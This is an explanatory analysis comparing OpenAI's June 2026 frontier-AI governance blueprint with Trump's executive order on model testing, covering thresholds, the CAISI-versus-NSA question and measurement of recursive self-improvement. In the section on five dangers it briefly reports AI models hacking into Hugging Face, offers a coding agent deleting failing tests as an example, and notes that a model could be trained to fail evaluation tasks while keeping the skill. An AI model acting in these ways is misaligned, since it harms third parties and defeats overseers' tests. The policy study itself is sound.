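# OpenAI's June 2026 policy paper on federal AI oversight and its differences with the White House

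## The paper, the executive order and the week both appeared

On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order on the security risks of the most capable AI models. The next day OpenAI posted a policy paper on much the same subject. Both are based on the idea that federal officials should be able to examine such models before the public can use them. Trump's order sets up voluntary testing for cyberattack risks only and gives an intelligence agency the deciding role. OpenAI wants Congress to make testing compulsory, cover more dangers and put a civilian office in charge. It also wants a single national law to replace state laws on the same risks.

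The official text of Executive Order 14409 is the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). OpenAI calls its paper, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint. Both concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Only a handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Google and OpenAI's closest rival, Anthropic.

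### The agencies and the terms

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a civilian office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It tests AI models under voluntary agreements with developers. By October it had changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name Reuters uses in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The change fits a wider federal switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", which Terrill describes in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (2026).

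The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. It is part of the defense department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

A pre-release evaluation tests a model's dangerous capabilities and the safeguards around them before the public can use the model. A tester might set the model to look for unknown flaws in widely used software, then check whether the safeguards stop an ordinary user from getting the same help. The evaluation produces a finding, whereas an approval requirement bars the developer from releasing the model until the government agrees. Lawyers also call this licensing or preclearance. American drug law works this way, and *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that some administration officials had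 publicly likened their early plans to an "FDA for AI", after the Food and Drug Administration. Much of the lobbying in May came from people who feared that a test would turn into a license. OpenAI proposes that the government make the test compulsory but leave the decision to release with the developer.

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same matter. It ordinarily requires an act of Congress, and it matters here because California, New York and Illinois had acted on frontier AI while Congress had not.

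### From Mythos to the signing

Trump took office in January 2025 intending to free AI companies from federal constraints. On his first day he rescinded an order in which President Biden had asked developers to run safety evaluations and to report on models with possible military uses, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. The mood changed in April 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that its new model, Mythos, was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software and might endanger computer systems around the world, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI CEO to Share Oversight Ideas in Wake of Trump AI Order* (2026), a Bloomberg story. Anthropic delayed the model's release, telling Semafor that it wanted to give others time to adapt (*Sam Altman goes to the Hill as OpenAI preps policy framework*). By early May, though, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could match Mythos, so one company's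 decision to hold back a model would do little to limit the risk.

The White House began to consider a formal federal role in vetting new models, and its officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans. Some officials wanted the government to get first access to new models but not the power to block them, Axios reported. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Claims Journal, the work on the order was led by Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, together with Bessent, who runs the Treasury, and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

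Their draft was ready in the third week of May, and Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* prints it in full. Under the draft, developers could choose to give the government access to their most cyber-capable models for up to 90 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", such as critical infrastructure operators, who would use the head start to fix their systems. The draft also barred interpreting these provisions as authorizing compulsory licensing.

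On Wednesday 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing in the Oval Office the following afternoon. Frazier and Rozenshtein recount in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026) that it called off the event about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already flying in. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

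Most accounts put David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, at the center of this. He still had influence with the president. Frazier and Rozenshtein report that Sacks telephoned Trump on the Thursday morning without other officials' knowledge, while Gizmodo, relying on Politico, puts the conversation on Wednesday night. In both accounts, Sacks argued that AI companies were already cooperating with the government, that a federal review could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary review might someday become compulsory. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order*, also gives Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, a key role, and Lennett adds Elon Musk.

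Other explanations are less strategic. Politico reported that some chief executives could not attend the ceremony and planned to send deputies. In Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), a source said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". Most of this comes from unnamed people, and more than one explanation could be true. Not all of Trump's supporters wanted the draft dropped. Days earlier, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative figures had urged the president to go further and make testing mandatory.

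Trump signed a revised version on 2 June, in private and without notice. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* describes the abandoned version as stricter, but it was stricter in little except the length of government access. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, found two notable differences. The signed order cuts the period of access from up to 90 days to up to 30; some in the industry had wanted 14. It also adds the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the drafters of the testing scheme must consult. The May draft had listed the director of NIST but not the Secretary.

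A source told Axios that Sacks got the window shortened and kept the scheme voluntary when others pushed to make it mandatory. Axios also reports that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, pressed for the sentence that rules out licensing. The May draft already contained that sentence word for word, so if the report is right, they must have either secured it before 21 May or defended it afterwards.

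The cut matters more the faster companies release models. A developer that takes part ships later than one that stays out, and Frazier and Rozenshtein consider 90 days a real disadvantage in a fast race, though one they would accept. They also cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, who pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. With a 90-day window, all six could have been in the queue at once. Apart from the cut, the industry got close to what it had protested against. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, concluded that Sacks had won the fight over delay but lost overall, because Trump signed practically the same document anyway.

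### What the order and the blueprint contain

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, and most of the June order concerns the government's own defenses. Section 1 states that the policy is to promote AI, avoid "overly burdensome regulation" and work with industry to harden government and private systems. Section 2 gives agencies 30 days for most of the defensive work. The military and the operators of national security systems must put cyber defense first. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) must issue binding directives for civilian federal networks and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools. The Treasury must form a clearinghouse, with voluntary help from industry, to find software flaws and coordinate the patches. Section 3 sets out the testing scheme. Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August,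 to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and design the voluntary framework for access. The director of the NSA sets the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Section 4 directs the Attorney General to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Section 5 is boilerplate, including a clause that the order creates no rights enforceable in court.

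The 30 days in section 3 end on the date the developer plans to give the model to other trusted partners. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* describes a 30-day review before any public release, but the public may have to wait longer because the partners get the model first.

OpenAI addressed its blueprint mainly to Congress, which can create a permanent agency, fund it and put new legal duties on companies. An executive order can't do any of these. The first of the plan's three parts is a national law on frontier safety, based on the rules California, New York and Illinois already have in common. Under this approach, which OpenAI calls "reverse federalism," states develop common rules first, and Congress then adopts them nationally and preempts state laws on the same risks. The second part would make CAISI a permanent, well-funded institution whose director reports to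 a Cabinet-level official. Once CAISI had the staff and equipment, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. CAISI would also certify private assessors and work out how to measure recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI accelerates AI development. The third part is a plan for the rest of the government, with tighter export controls on advanced chips, a ban on unevaluated frontier systems on government devices, and investment in defenses against biological and cyber attack.

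The executive order was signed on 2 June 2026. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) has the same date on its cover, but the web post that released it is dated 3 June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI a markup* dates the blueprint to 2 June, "the day after" the order, which would put the signing on 1 June. The one-day interval is right if counted to the web post. The blueprint refers to the order by title, so OpenAI was either still editing the blueprint on the day of the signing or knew about the order in advance.

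### Altman's day in Washington

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, presented the blueprint to reporters in Washington on the morning of Wednesday 3 June. He called the executive order a "validation" of the company's own efforts to develop a regulatory framework, Politico reported in *OpenAI diverges from White House on AI* (2026). The blueprint describes the order as "an important step forward". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had praised it more warmly in an earlier post on X: "The new EO gets the balance right", quoted in SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026).

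The praise was generous, given that the order lacked the compulsory testing OpenAI wanted. But Trump and OpenAI both wanted the government to see powerful models early, and neither wanted an approval requirement. Lehane told reporters it was too soon to discuss one before a robust evaluation system existed. The order also left much undecided, including what the reviews would involve and which agencies would carry them out, and its 60-day deadline gave OpenAI time to press for a larger role for CAISI.

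Altman spent the day in meetings, first with administration officials at the White House and then on Capitol Hill, where Semafor lists meetings with House Speaker Mike Johnson, Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer, Senator Bernie Sanders and House Democrats working on AI policy. On the way into the office of House Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries, Altman said that policymakers could reconcile Trump's order with OpenAI's recommendations, including mandatory review. According to ARY News' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals*, he also meant to argue against licensing, at a time when OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and new federal requirements could reduce its profits.

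Altman's hour with Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, was on a different subject. Sanders had just proposed a one-time 50% tax on the stock of big AI companies to finance a public wealth fund, and *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman's private one-hour meeting* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026) describes the meeting as an overture from Altman. Sanders had already dismissed the June order as "voluntary" and said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Congress also looked unlikely to pass a law that year. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, answered "It's June" when Semafor asked whether Congress could pass something in 2026.

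### The choices on which they can be compared

The June order and the blueprint differ in legal form and in scope, but anyone who designs a federal testing system has to make the same five choices:

- Which models does the government test, and for which dangers? The order covers cyber capabilities only, above a threshold that the NSA sets in a classified process.
- Who runs the tests? OpenAI names CAISI, which does not appear in the order at all.
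- Must developers take part? Under the order they may; under the blueprint the makers of the most capable models eventually must.
- Does a bad result stop a release? Neither Trump nor OpenAI would give the testers that power.
- What may states still do? The June order leaves state law alone. Trump had dealt with it separately, in an order of December 2025 and a legislative framework of March 2026, both of which appear in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). OpenAI would have Congress preempt state laws on frontier safety, but only once a federal law is in place.

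## Deciding which models are tested and for which dangers

Any testing system needs a rule for which models officials will examine. A broad rule makes testers review many harmless models and small companies pay for unnecessary reviews, while a narrow one can let a dangerous model reach the public untested. Trump and OpenAI both chose narrow rules, aimed at a few models from a few companies, and neither has published a numerical threshold that developers could check their own models against.

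### The classified benchmark

Under the order published in the Federal Register, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA build a classified benchmark, which is a fixed set of scored tasks, and determine the threshold. The order then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director, who must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The phrase could refer to the threshold or to the verdict on each model. Mingyan Liu, writing in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), reads it as both, and objects that one official would set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors.

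Officials briefed companies on the finished framework on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source (its developer does not release the trained model for download), has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. Axios' sources had seen no clear definition of "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", and a person familiar with the briefing told Fortune (2026) the same. Officials may have a classified threshold that they did not show the companies. But a month later, in Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), a source described the definition as the government telling industry "you know when you're making" such a model. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed the choice of models as unsettled.

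The reported definition refers to "national security risks", which could include more than hacking, and unlike the order, it exempts open models. That exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, because a company can withdraw a closed model but can't recall downloaded copies of an open one. It also leaves out China's open models, though a voluntary scheme was never likely to reach them. A source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) says the scheme depends on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces", and "China doesn't care about that".

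The NSA itself may not want a short list. In late August its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, according to DiMolfetta (2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

### Whether the threshold should be secret

The day after the signing, Chris Lehane of OpenAI asked, "When do you hit the capability threshold?" and said he wanted the White House to "establish some criteria", according to SiliconANGLE. Politico reported, in a story reposted by Simple News Channel, that if the benchmark is classified, companies may struggle to tell when or whether the NSA will scrutinize a new model. Companies fix launch dates and sign up customers well in advance, so an unexpected 30-day review is expensive. The law firm Ropes & Gray adds that the criteria will not go through notice and comment, the usual procedure in which an agency publishes a draft rule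 and the public can respond.

This is a smaller problem for OpenAI than Lehane made it sound. The order lets a developer ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies, and agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". OpenAI also attended the August briefing. Companies that nobody briefed have the most reason to complain, and Semafor reports industry concern that they may stay out of the scheme because they know too little about it.

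Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether officials treat similar models alike. On 22 June OpenAI released an update of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work that scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of AI agents' cyber skills. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) describes it as a rival to Anthropic's Mythos. Ten days earlier the government had put export controls on two Anthropic models, yet OpenAI's release drew little political reaction. Differences between the two cases may have justified the different responses, but outsiders can't judge that without a published standard.

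There is a good case for keeping some of this secret. Hickok (2026) criticizes the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* but grants that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. A columnist at Semafor makes a similar point about offensive cyber skills in general. A public test can also stop measuring what it was built to measure. If the tasks leak into training data, a model can score well by remembering the answers. A developer who wants to avoid review could instead train a model to fail those tasks while keeping the underlying skill.

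These are reasons to hide the test's tasks, but they don't require the government to hide the rule for who has to take it. Under a proposal published in Tech Policy Press, officials would keep the attack tests classified but publish a separate screening rule, based on computing power or capability and updated over time, so that developers know whether the government is reviewing them. This would address Lehane's point without giving attackers anything useful.

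### "The most capable" models

OpenAI's paper doesn't answer Lehane's question. It would apply the compulsory test to "the most capable frontier models" and keep the requirement "narrowly targeted", but it doesn't specify a score or amount of computing power that would identify those models. It also asks for "clear thresholds" for retesting later versions but proposes none. The retesting rule matters because companies now improve models through frequent updates, which is how GPT-5.5-Cyber reached its June score. Requiring a new federal test for every small update would slow releases to the testers' pace, but a rule that covered only new model names would have missed the GPT-5.5-Cyber update.

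"Most capable" is also a relative standard. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls "frontier" a "moving relative benchmark". There is always a most capable model, whether or not it is dangerous. A model that would have caused alarm in April 2026 may no longer be among the most capable a year later, although it can do just as much damage. A standard based on a fixed level of danger would avoid both problems, but someone would have to define that level.

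Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology points out that OpenAI's promise to spare start-ups also depends on the unspecified threshold for the frontier tier. A young company that crossed it would face all the audit and testing duties at once. Whether this protects competition or incumbents depends on where Congress sets the threshold and who pays for the audits and tests.

### Cyberattack alone, or five dangers

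Where the June order tests only for cyber capabilities, OpenAI wants companies to evaluate their models for five dangers:

- **Cyber.** A model breaks into a hospital's network. It finds a server that nobody has updated, takes a password from it and works its way to the patient records.
- **CBRN**, meaning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Someone with little laboratory training tries to grow a dangerous virus and asks the model why each attempt failed. If the answers are good enough, that person no longer needs an expert.
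- **Loss of control.** A model acts in ways its developer can't direct or stop. There was a small real case in July 2026, when OpenAI's models hacked into another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI confirmed it, and Anthropic then disclosed that its models had done the same three times, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.
- **Misalignment.** A model pursues something other than what its developer intended. Told to make a program pass its tests, a coding agent deletes the tests that fail. An engineer who notices can undo this, so misalignment need not mean loss of control, though it is one way to get there.
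- **Progress towards RSI.** An AI system designs experiments for its successor, runs them and decides which results to keep. The successor does this faster, and the interval between generations shrinks.

These five duties fall on the companies. OpenAI is vaguer about CAISI's own test, which would assess "frontier capabilities", the safeguards and the risk of the system as deployed. It wants other agencies to lend CAISI staff and data on cyber and CBRN, so CAISI would probably test for those two dangers first. Congress would have to decide the rest.

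A model that is highly capable in virology but weak at hacking would therefore concern OpenAI's testers but fall below the order's threshold. The narrower scope has some logic. Mythos had just shown that the cyber danger was real, and a tester can see whether a break-in worked. The order's remedy, a head start for trusted partners, also suits software because they can use the time to patch flaws, but 30 days is too short to protect people against a new virus. To cover biology, Trump's scheme would need a different response to a bad test result as well as a longer list of dangers.

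The 2026 International AI Safety Report sorts frontier risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks such as mass job displacement, according to a summary by the Center for American Progress. The order covers one part of misuse. OpenAI's list adds malfunctions and all other misuse that could kill many people. Neither list covers systemic risks. Khan considers OpenAI's focus on catastrophe defensible but convenient, because it leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and lost jobs, the harms that lead to most AI regulation and most of its cost to companies.

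Khan's complaint that OpenAI never defines "severe risk" is correct. The blueprint names subject areas and refers once to "catastrophic outcomes", but sets no level of harm, such as a number of deaths or a sum of money. It therefore doesn't distinguish a cyberattack that closes one clinic for a day from one that cuts power to a whole region. Khan finds the same undefined term in the sections on evaluation duties, whistleblower protection and liability. The related term "critical safety incident" could also be hard to define. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable one. But the gap looks fixable, because OpenAI wants Congress to build on state laws, and California's law, which is already in force, has definitions that Congress could borrow or amend.

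### Measuring recursive self-improvement

In the blueprint, OpenAI calls recursive self-improvement (RSI) "potentially the most consequential frontier safety issue of the coming decade". If AI speeds up AI research, models could improve faster than people can study them or write rules for them, and companies and countries would feel more pressure to race. Governments also can't see much of this work because it happens inside the labs.

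OpenAI therefore asks CAISI to work with developers, academics, security agencies and foreign partners to develop methods, benchmarks and indicators for RSI as "an urgent priority". Developers would share their measurements, which outside assessors would check periodically. The assessors would also examine powerful models in internal use, how secure those models are and how well their developers monitor them. The aim is for policymakers to know how quickly RSI is advancing and whether safeguards are keeping up.

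Khan thinks an obligation to monitor something the field can't yet define binds nobody until a measure exists. OpenAI concedes much of this, writing that policymakers "lack reliable ways to measure progress". But it has published a fair amount of data on its own research since June.

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours in total than people. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the 3.1 figure counts running time, 24.8 hours for each eight-hour human day, often from several agents at once.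 Time an agent spends on a dead end therefore counts as much as time that produces a finding.

Success rates are more informative. OpenAI sorts tasks by how long a person would need and estimates how often agents finish them unaided. Between March and October, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Rates also varied widely by type of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

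Even these rates don't measure how much faster research is moving. Suppose agents do half the work on a project ten times as fast as people, while people do the other half at the old speed. The project takes 0.5 + 0.5/10 = 0.55 of the original time, so it goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast agents could only double the speed. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottleneck. It also reports a record number of experiments per researcher in August, but its computing power had grown a lot too, so agents alone don't explain the record.

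METR, an outside nonprofit that tests AI models, treated the automation of AI research as one of two main threats when it examined GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an older OpenAI model. It relied largely on "time horizon", the length of the tasks a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take people. METR projected this measure six months ahead and expected low risk if the trend continued, but it couldn't rule out a sudden break. It based its judgment partly on statements from OpenAI.

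Khan is right that there is no agreed measure of RSI, but a reporting duty could start without one. Congress could require every large developer to publish success rates by task length, as OpenAI already does, and CAISI could refine the method later. CAISI would have to standardize it soon, though, because OpenAI's figures come from its own automated grader, and another company's grader might give higher scores for the same work. Khan's warning that whoever defines the RSI benchmark "defines what counts as dangerous" applies here, since the developers would supply both the data and much of the expertise.

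A trigger is harder to set than a reporting duty because it needs a single number and a reason for choosing it. Nobody has proposed a convincing number for recursive self-improvement (RSI), and loss of control is even harder to measure. Officials can count break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, but a count of past incidents is a poor guide to how a more capable model would behave, and OpenAI itself warns that such models can become harder to monitor.

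Any test tied to release may also come too late to catch RSI, since a model can speed up research for months before the public sees it. OpenAI therefore wants periodic assessments in addition to the release test. They would apply to developers "above specified capability thresholds", but OpenAI again doesn't say what those thresholds are. The company has already seen work shift to models that a trigger doesn't cover. On 7 August it restricted research on its new model Astra to more secure systems, after early evidence that Astra might have "critical" cyber capabilities. Over the next week, the computing power that went to Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analyzed fell by 59.2%, but other models took up about 85% of what Astra lost, so the total amount of work barely changed.

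### Three triggers and one invented model

Lawmakers can decide which models a rule covers by training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), by scores on capability tests, or by an official's designation. Several bills in Congress use training compute, which is the most predictable of the three because developers can estimate it before training begins. The June order combines a capability test with an official's designation.

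Each of them could miss the same model. For example, a company of forty people might take a free open model, train it for three more weeks on hacking exercises and plan to publish the result as Kestrel. With good tools and repeated attempts, Kestrel would break into corporate networks about as well as the best closed models, but it would be ordinary at everything else.

- **Compute.** Suppose the line is 10^26 operations, and Kestrel took 2 × 10^25, including the training of the original model. It is a factor of five below the line, so nobody tests it. A much larger model that can barely hack would be tested.
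- **Measured capability.** Suppose a model qualifies if it solves 70% of the hacking tasks. The testers give Kestrel basic tools and one attempt at each task, and it solves 55%. A criminal who lets it retry all night will do better. More attempts and better tools would fix this, but they take time, and someone must first know that Kestrel deserves a test.
- **Designation.** Officials could use their judgment and include Kestrel anyway, which is the main attraction of this method. Under the definition reported in August they would leave it out, because the model is open. Judgment can also go wrong in the other direction. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could hold back one company's model and let a competitor's through, in secret.

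The public screen proposed in Tech Policy Press would catch Kestrel only if it included a capability test that small companies could run themselves. If the screen measured only compute, Kestrel would never reach the classified test.

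## Choosing the agency that runs the tests

OpenAI wants CAISI to test the models that cross the threshold, and its blueprint would make the center the government's "primary institution for frontier AI safety". The June order does not mention CAISI. It includes the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, only as one of the offices that the scheme's designers must consult, through the director of NIST.

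Under the order published in the Federal Register, the NSA designates the covered models but designs the benchmark and the voluntary framework jointly with the Treasury and CISA. Participating developers give access to "the Federal Government", and the order doesn't specify which agency's staff will run the review. News reports soon reduced the question of who runs the tests to a choice between CAISI and the NSA. SiliconANGLE wrote that the White House had put the NSA "in charge of evaluating potential risks", and Politico, in a story reposted by Simple News Channel, described the NSA as leading the evaluations.

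Austin and Barsky (2026) come closer in *Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight*, a law firm's note to clients, where they write that the order gives both the NSA and the Treasury central roles. Concern about the banks helps explain the Treasury's role. After Mythos appeared, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives into a hurried meeting, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was receptive to Treasury secretary Scott Bessent's worries about the financial sector. CISA was in a weaker position. IFP notes that CISA still had no access to Mythos weeks after the release.

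The shorthand is right in one respect, since the NSA does decide which models the scheme covers. Breaking Defense (2026) notes that developers can't opt out of this part, and quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute: "Being labeled a 'covered frontier model' isn't voluntary at all." But the NSA would usually need a developer's help to examine a model that nobody outside the company can use, so Koopman's objection applies mainly to models already on the market.

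### How CAISI came to be left out

The Commerce Department created CAISI in November 2023, at President Biden's direction, as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave it its present mission and removed "safety" from its name. He said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The center stayed inside NIST as industry's main point of contact for testing. A September 2026 executive order led to its newest name, CAISSI (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

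OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the institute in August 2024. CAISI later renegotiated both to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. By May 2026, when it signed up three more developers, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models the public has never seen, as PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* reports. That is a little more than one a month over the 30 months since its creation, though the pace was slower at first. Companies were releasing about two models a month in the spring of 2026, by Neil Chilson's count. The evaluations surely varied in depth, but CAISI would probably have to speed up to test every important release.

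CAISI's announcement of the May agreements disappeared from its website days after it was posted. A source told Axios that staff "were told to take down the page with no explanation" (*AI executive action stalled by infighting*, 2026). Neither the White House nor the Commerce Department would say on the record why.

The most likely explanation for CAISI's omission from the order is a turf war. Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, in *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, a Washington Post story from the same month, describe an administration sharply divided over a plan to give intelligence agencies a bigger role in evaluating models. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* calls it a "knife fight" between the Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies and officials friendly to industry. CyberScoop reported that by the time of the abandoned May signing,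 the draft assigned the testing to the NSA, the Treasury and other agencies. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) described the plans as a sign that the administration preferred that the intelligence agencies lead. Given this fight, the omission of CAISI was probably deliberate.

A week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a letter to the national cyber director and the president's science adviser. Budd (2026) praised the NSA's expertise but asked the administration to let the NSA and CAISI work together and to let CAISI publish. He cited CAISI's reports on security flaws in models from DeepSeek,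 a Chinese developer. CAISI has since published assessments of other Chinese models.

OpenAI has been more tactful. Its later post, *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, describes CAISI as "created under President Biden and strengthened under President Trump". "Strengthened" is generous, because although Trump's officials signed up three more developers and asked for more money, they left the center out of the one order that set up federal testing.

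### What CAISI has and what it would need

OpenAI doesn't want to hand CAISI the compulsory test at once. Its blueprint first asks the government to give the center:

- a statute that makes it permanent and defines its powers, since at present a Commerce secretary can rename and redirect it;
- enough money to test models, write standards, certify private assessors and work with other agencies and foreign partners;
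- a director who reports to the Commerce Secretary or another senior Cabinet-level official;
- fast hiring at competitive pay, on the model of CHIPS for America, the federal program that subsidizes chip factories, along with temporary "tours of duty" for experts from outside;
- staff and data from the security and science agencies, on cyber and CBRN threats among others;
- access to classified computing, either its own or borrowed from another agency or a commercial provider.

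Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI research and measurement in fiscal 2026 and set aside $10 million of it for CAISI, according to a letter from House members that the advocacy group ARI (2026) posted. IFP puts CAISI's funding at about $15 million by adding half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. It estimates the full cost of a technical employee at around $350,000 a year, so $15 million would pay for about 43 people if CAISI spent nothing on computers, contractors or anything else.

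NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) shows that the administration's fiscal 2027 request would raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million, while cutting NIST's laboratory programs as a whole from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. (IFP gives the CAISI request as $27 million.) Either amount would cover what IFP calls a "limited" CAISI, which would cost $26 million and could run basic tests for the main dangers. A fully equipped one would cost $84 million. IFP notes that the administration prepared its request before Mythos came out.

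Even $84 million may be too low for OpenAI's plan. IFP's estimate covered the tasks in Trump's July 2025 AI Action Plan, which didn't include compulsory testing of every top model or a system for certifying private assessors. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed $100 million in an amendment that summer but withdrew it because nobody yet knew what CAISI would need, FedScoop reports. Both sums are small by federal standards. If the US spent the same share of its government budget on CAISI as Britain spends on its own AI testing institute, CAISI would get $850 million a year, IFP calculates.

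Most of the money would go to staff. Khan explains that running tests on a finished model is cheap compared with training one, and that the main expenses are expert staff and secure computing rooms. IFP budgets computing at only 8% of its base cost for staff and overhead. It assumes a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, but says senior researchers would need more. Khan notes that CHIPS-style authority speeds up hiring but doesn't close the pay gap with the labs.

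Getting knowledge from the security agencies could be harder for CAISI than paying for staff. For example, a CAISI tester might need to know whether a model's advice on making a nerve agent would really work. A government chemist may know, but only from classified work, and the tester may lack the clearance to be told. Khan writes that the clearances and channels for passing such material to a Commerce Department office don't yet exist in usable form, and that setting them up could be harder than gathering the intelligence was.

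OpenAI is right to want CAISI built up before testing becomes compulsory, but it doesn't propose a way to tell when CAISI is ready. The requirement would begin once CAISI has "sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity", but the blueprint gives no staffing level or date and names no official to make the decision. Congress could therefore postpone the requirement indefinitely by underfunding CAISI, without voting against it. Underfunding would also weaken the requirement once it took effect, because OpenAI's proposal would let developers release a model if CAISI missed its deadline.

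### Civilian testers or security agencies

Chris Lehane of OpenAI argued for CAISI on practical grounds. He told reporters that it "has the capability to really do the type of sophisticated testing" required and already has a relationship with the companies. Politico added that the NSA had no such relationship. The NSA did lack formal testing agreements, but Axios had reported in April that it was using Anthropic's Mythos, even though the Pentagon, its parent department, had blacklisted the company. Using a model is different from having an agreed procedure for testing it before release, so Lehane had a point. It would no longer hold if the NSA signed agreements of its own, which a new framework would give it a reason to do.

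Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, offered a more lasting reason in a post that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. Ball thinks the way to keep testing from becoming licensing is to have a civilian agency test "in primarily non-classified ways". He writes that classifying the process makes the test more likely to become a license that is compulsory in practice.

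The post doesn't explain how that would happen, but secret tests could plausibly lead to it. A company that knows the test can run it itself, publish its score and dispute a government finding it thinks is wrong. If the test is secret, a company can be sure of passing only by asking the agency. A cautious company will then wait for the agency's informal approval before it launches, and customers and insurers may start to expect that approval. The company would then need permission in practice, although no law requires it.

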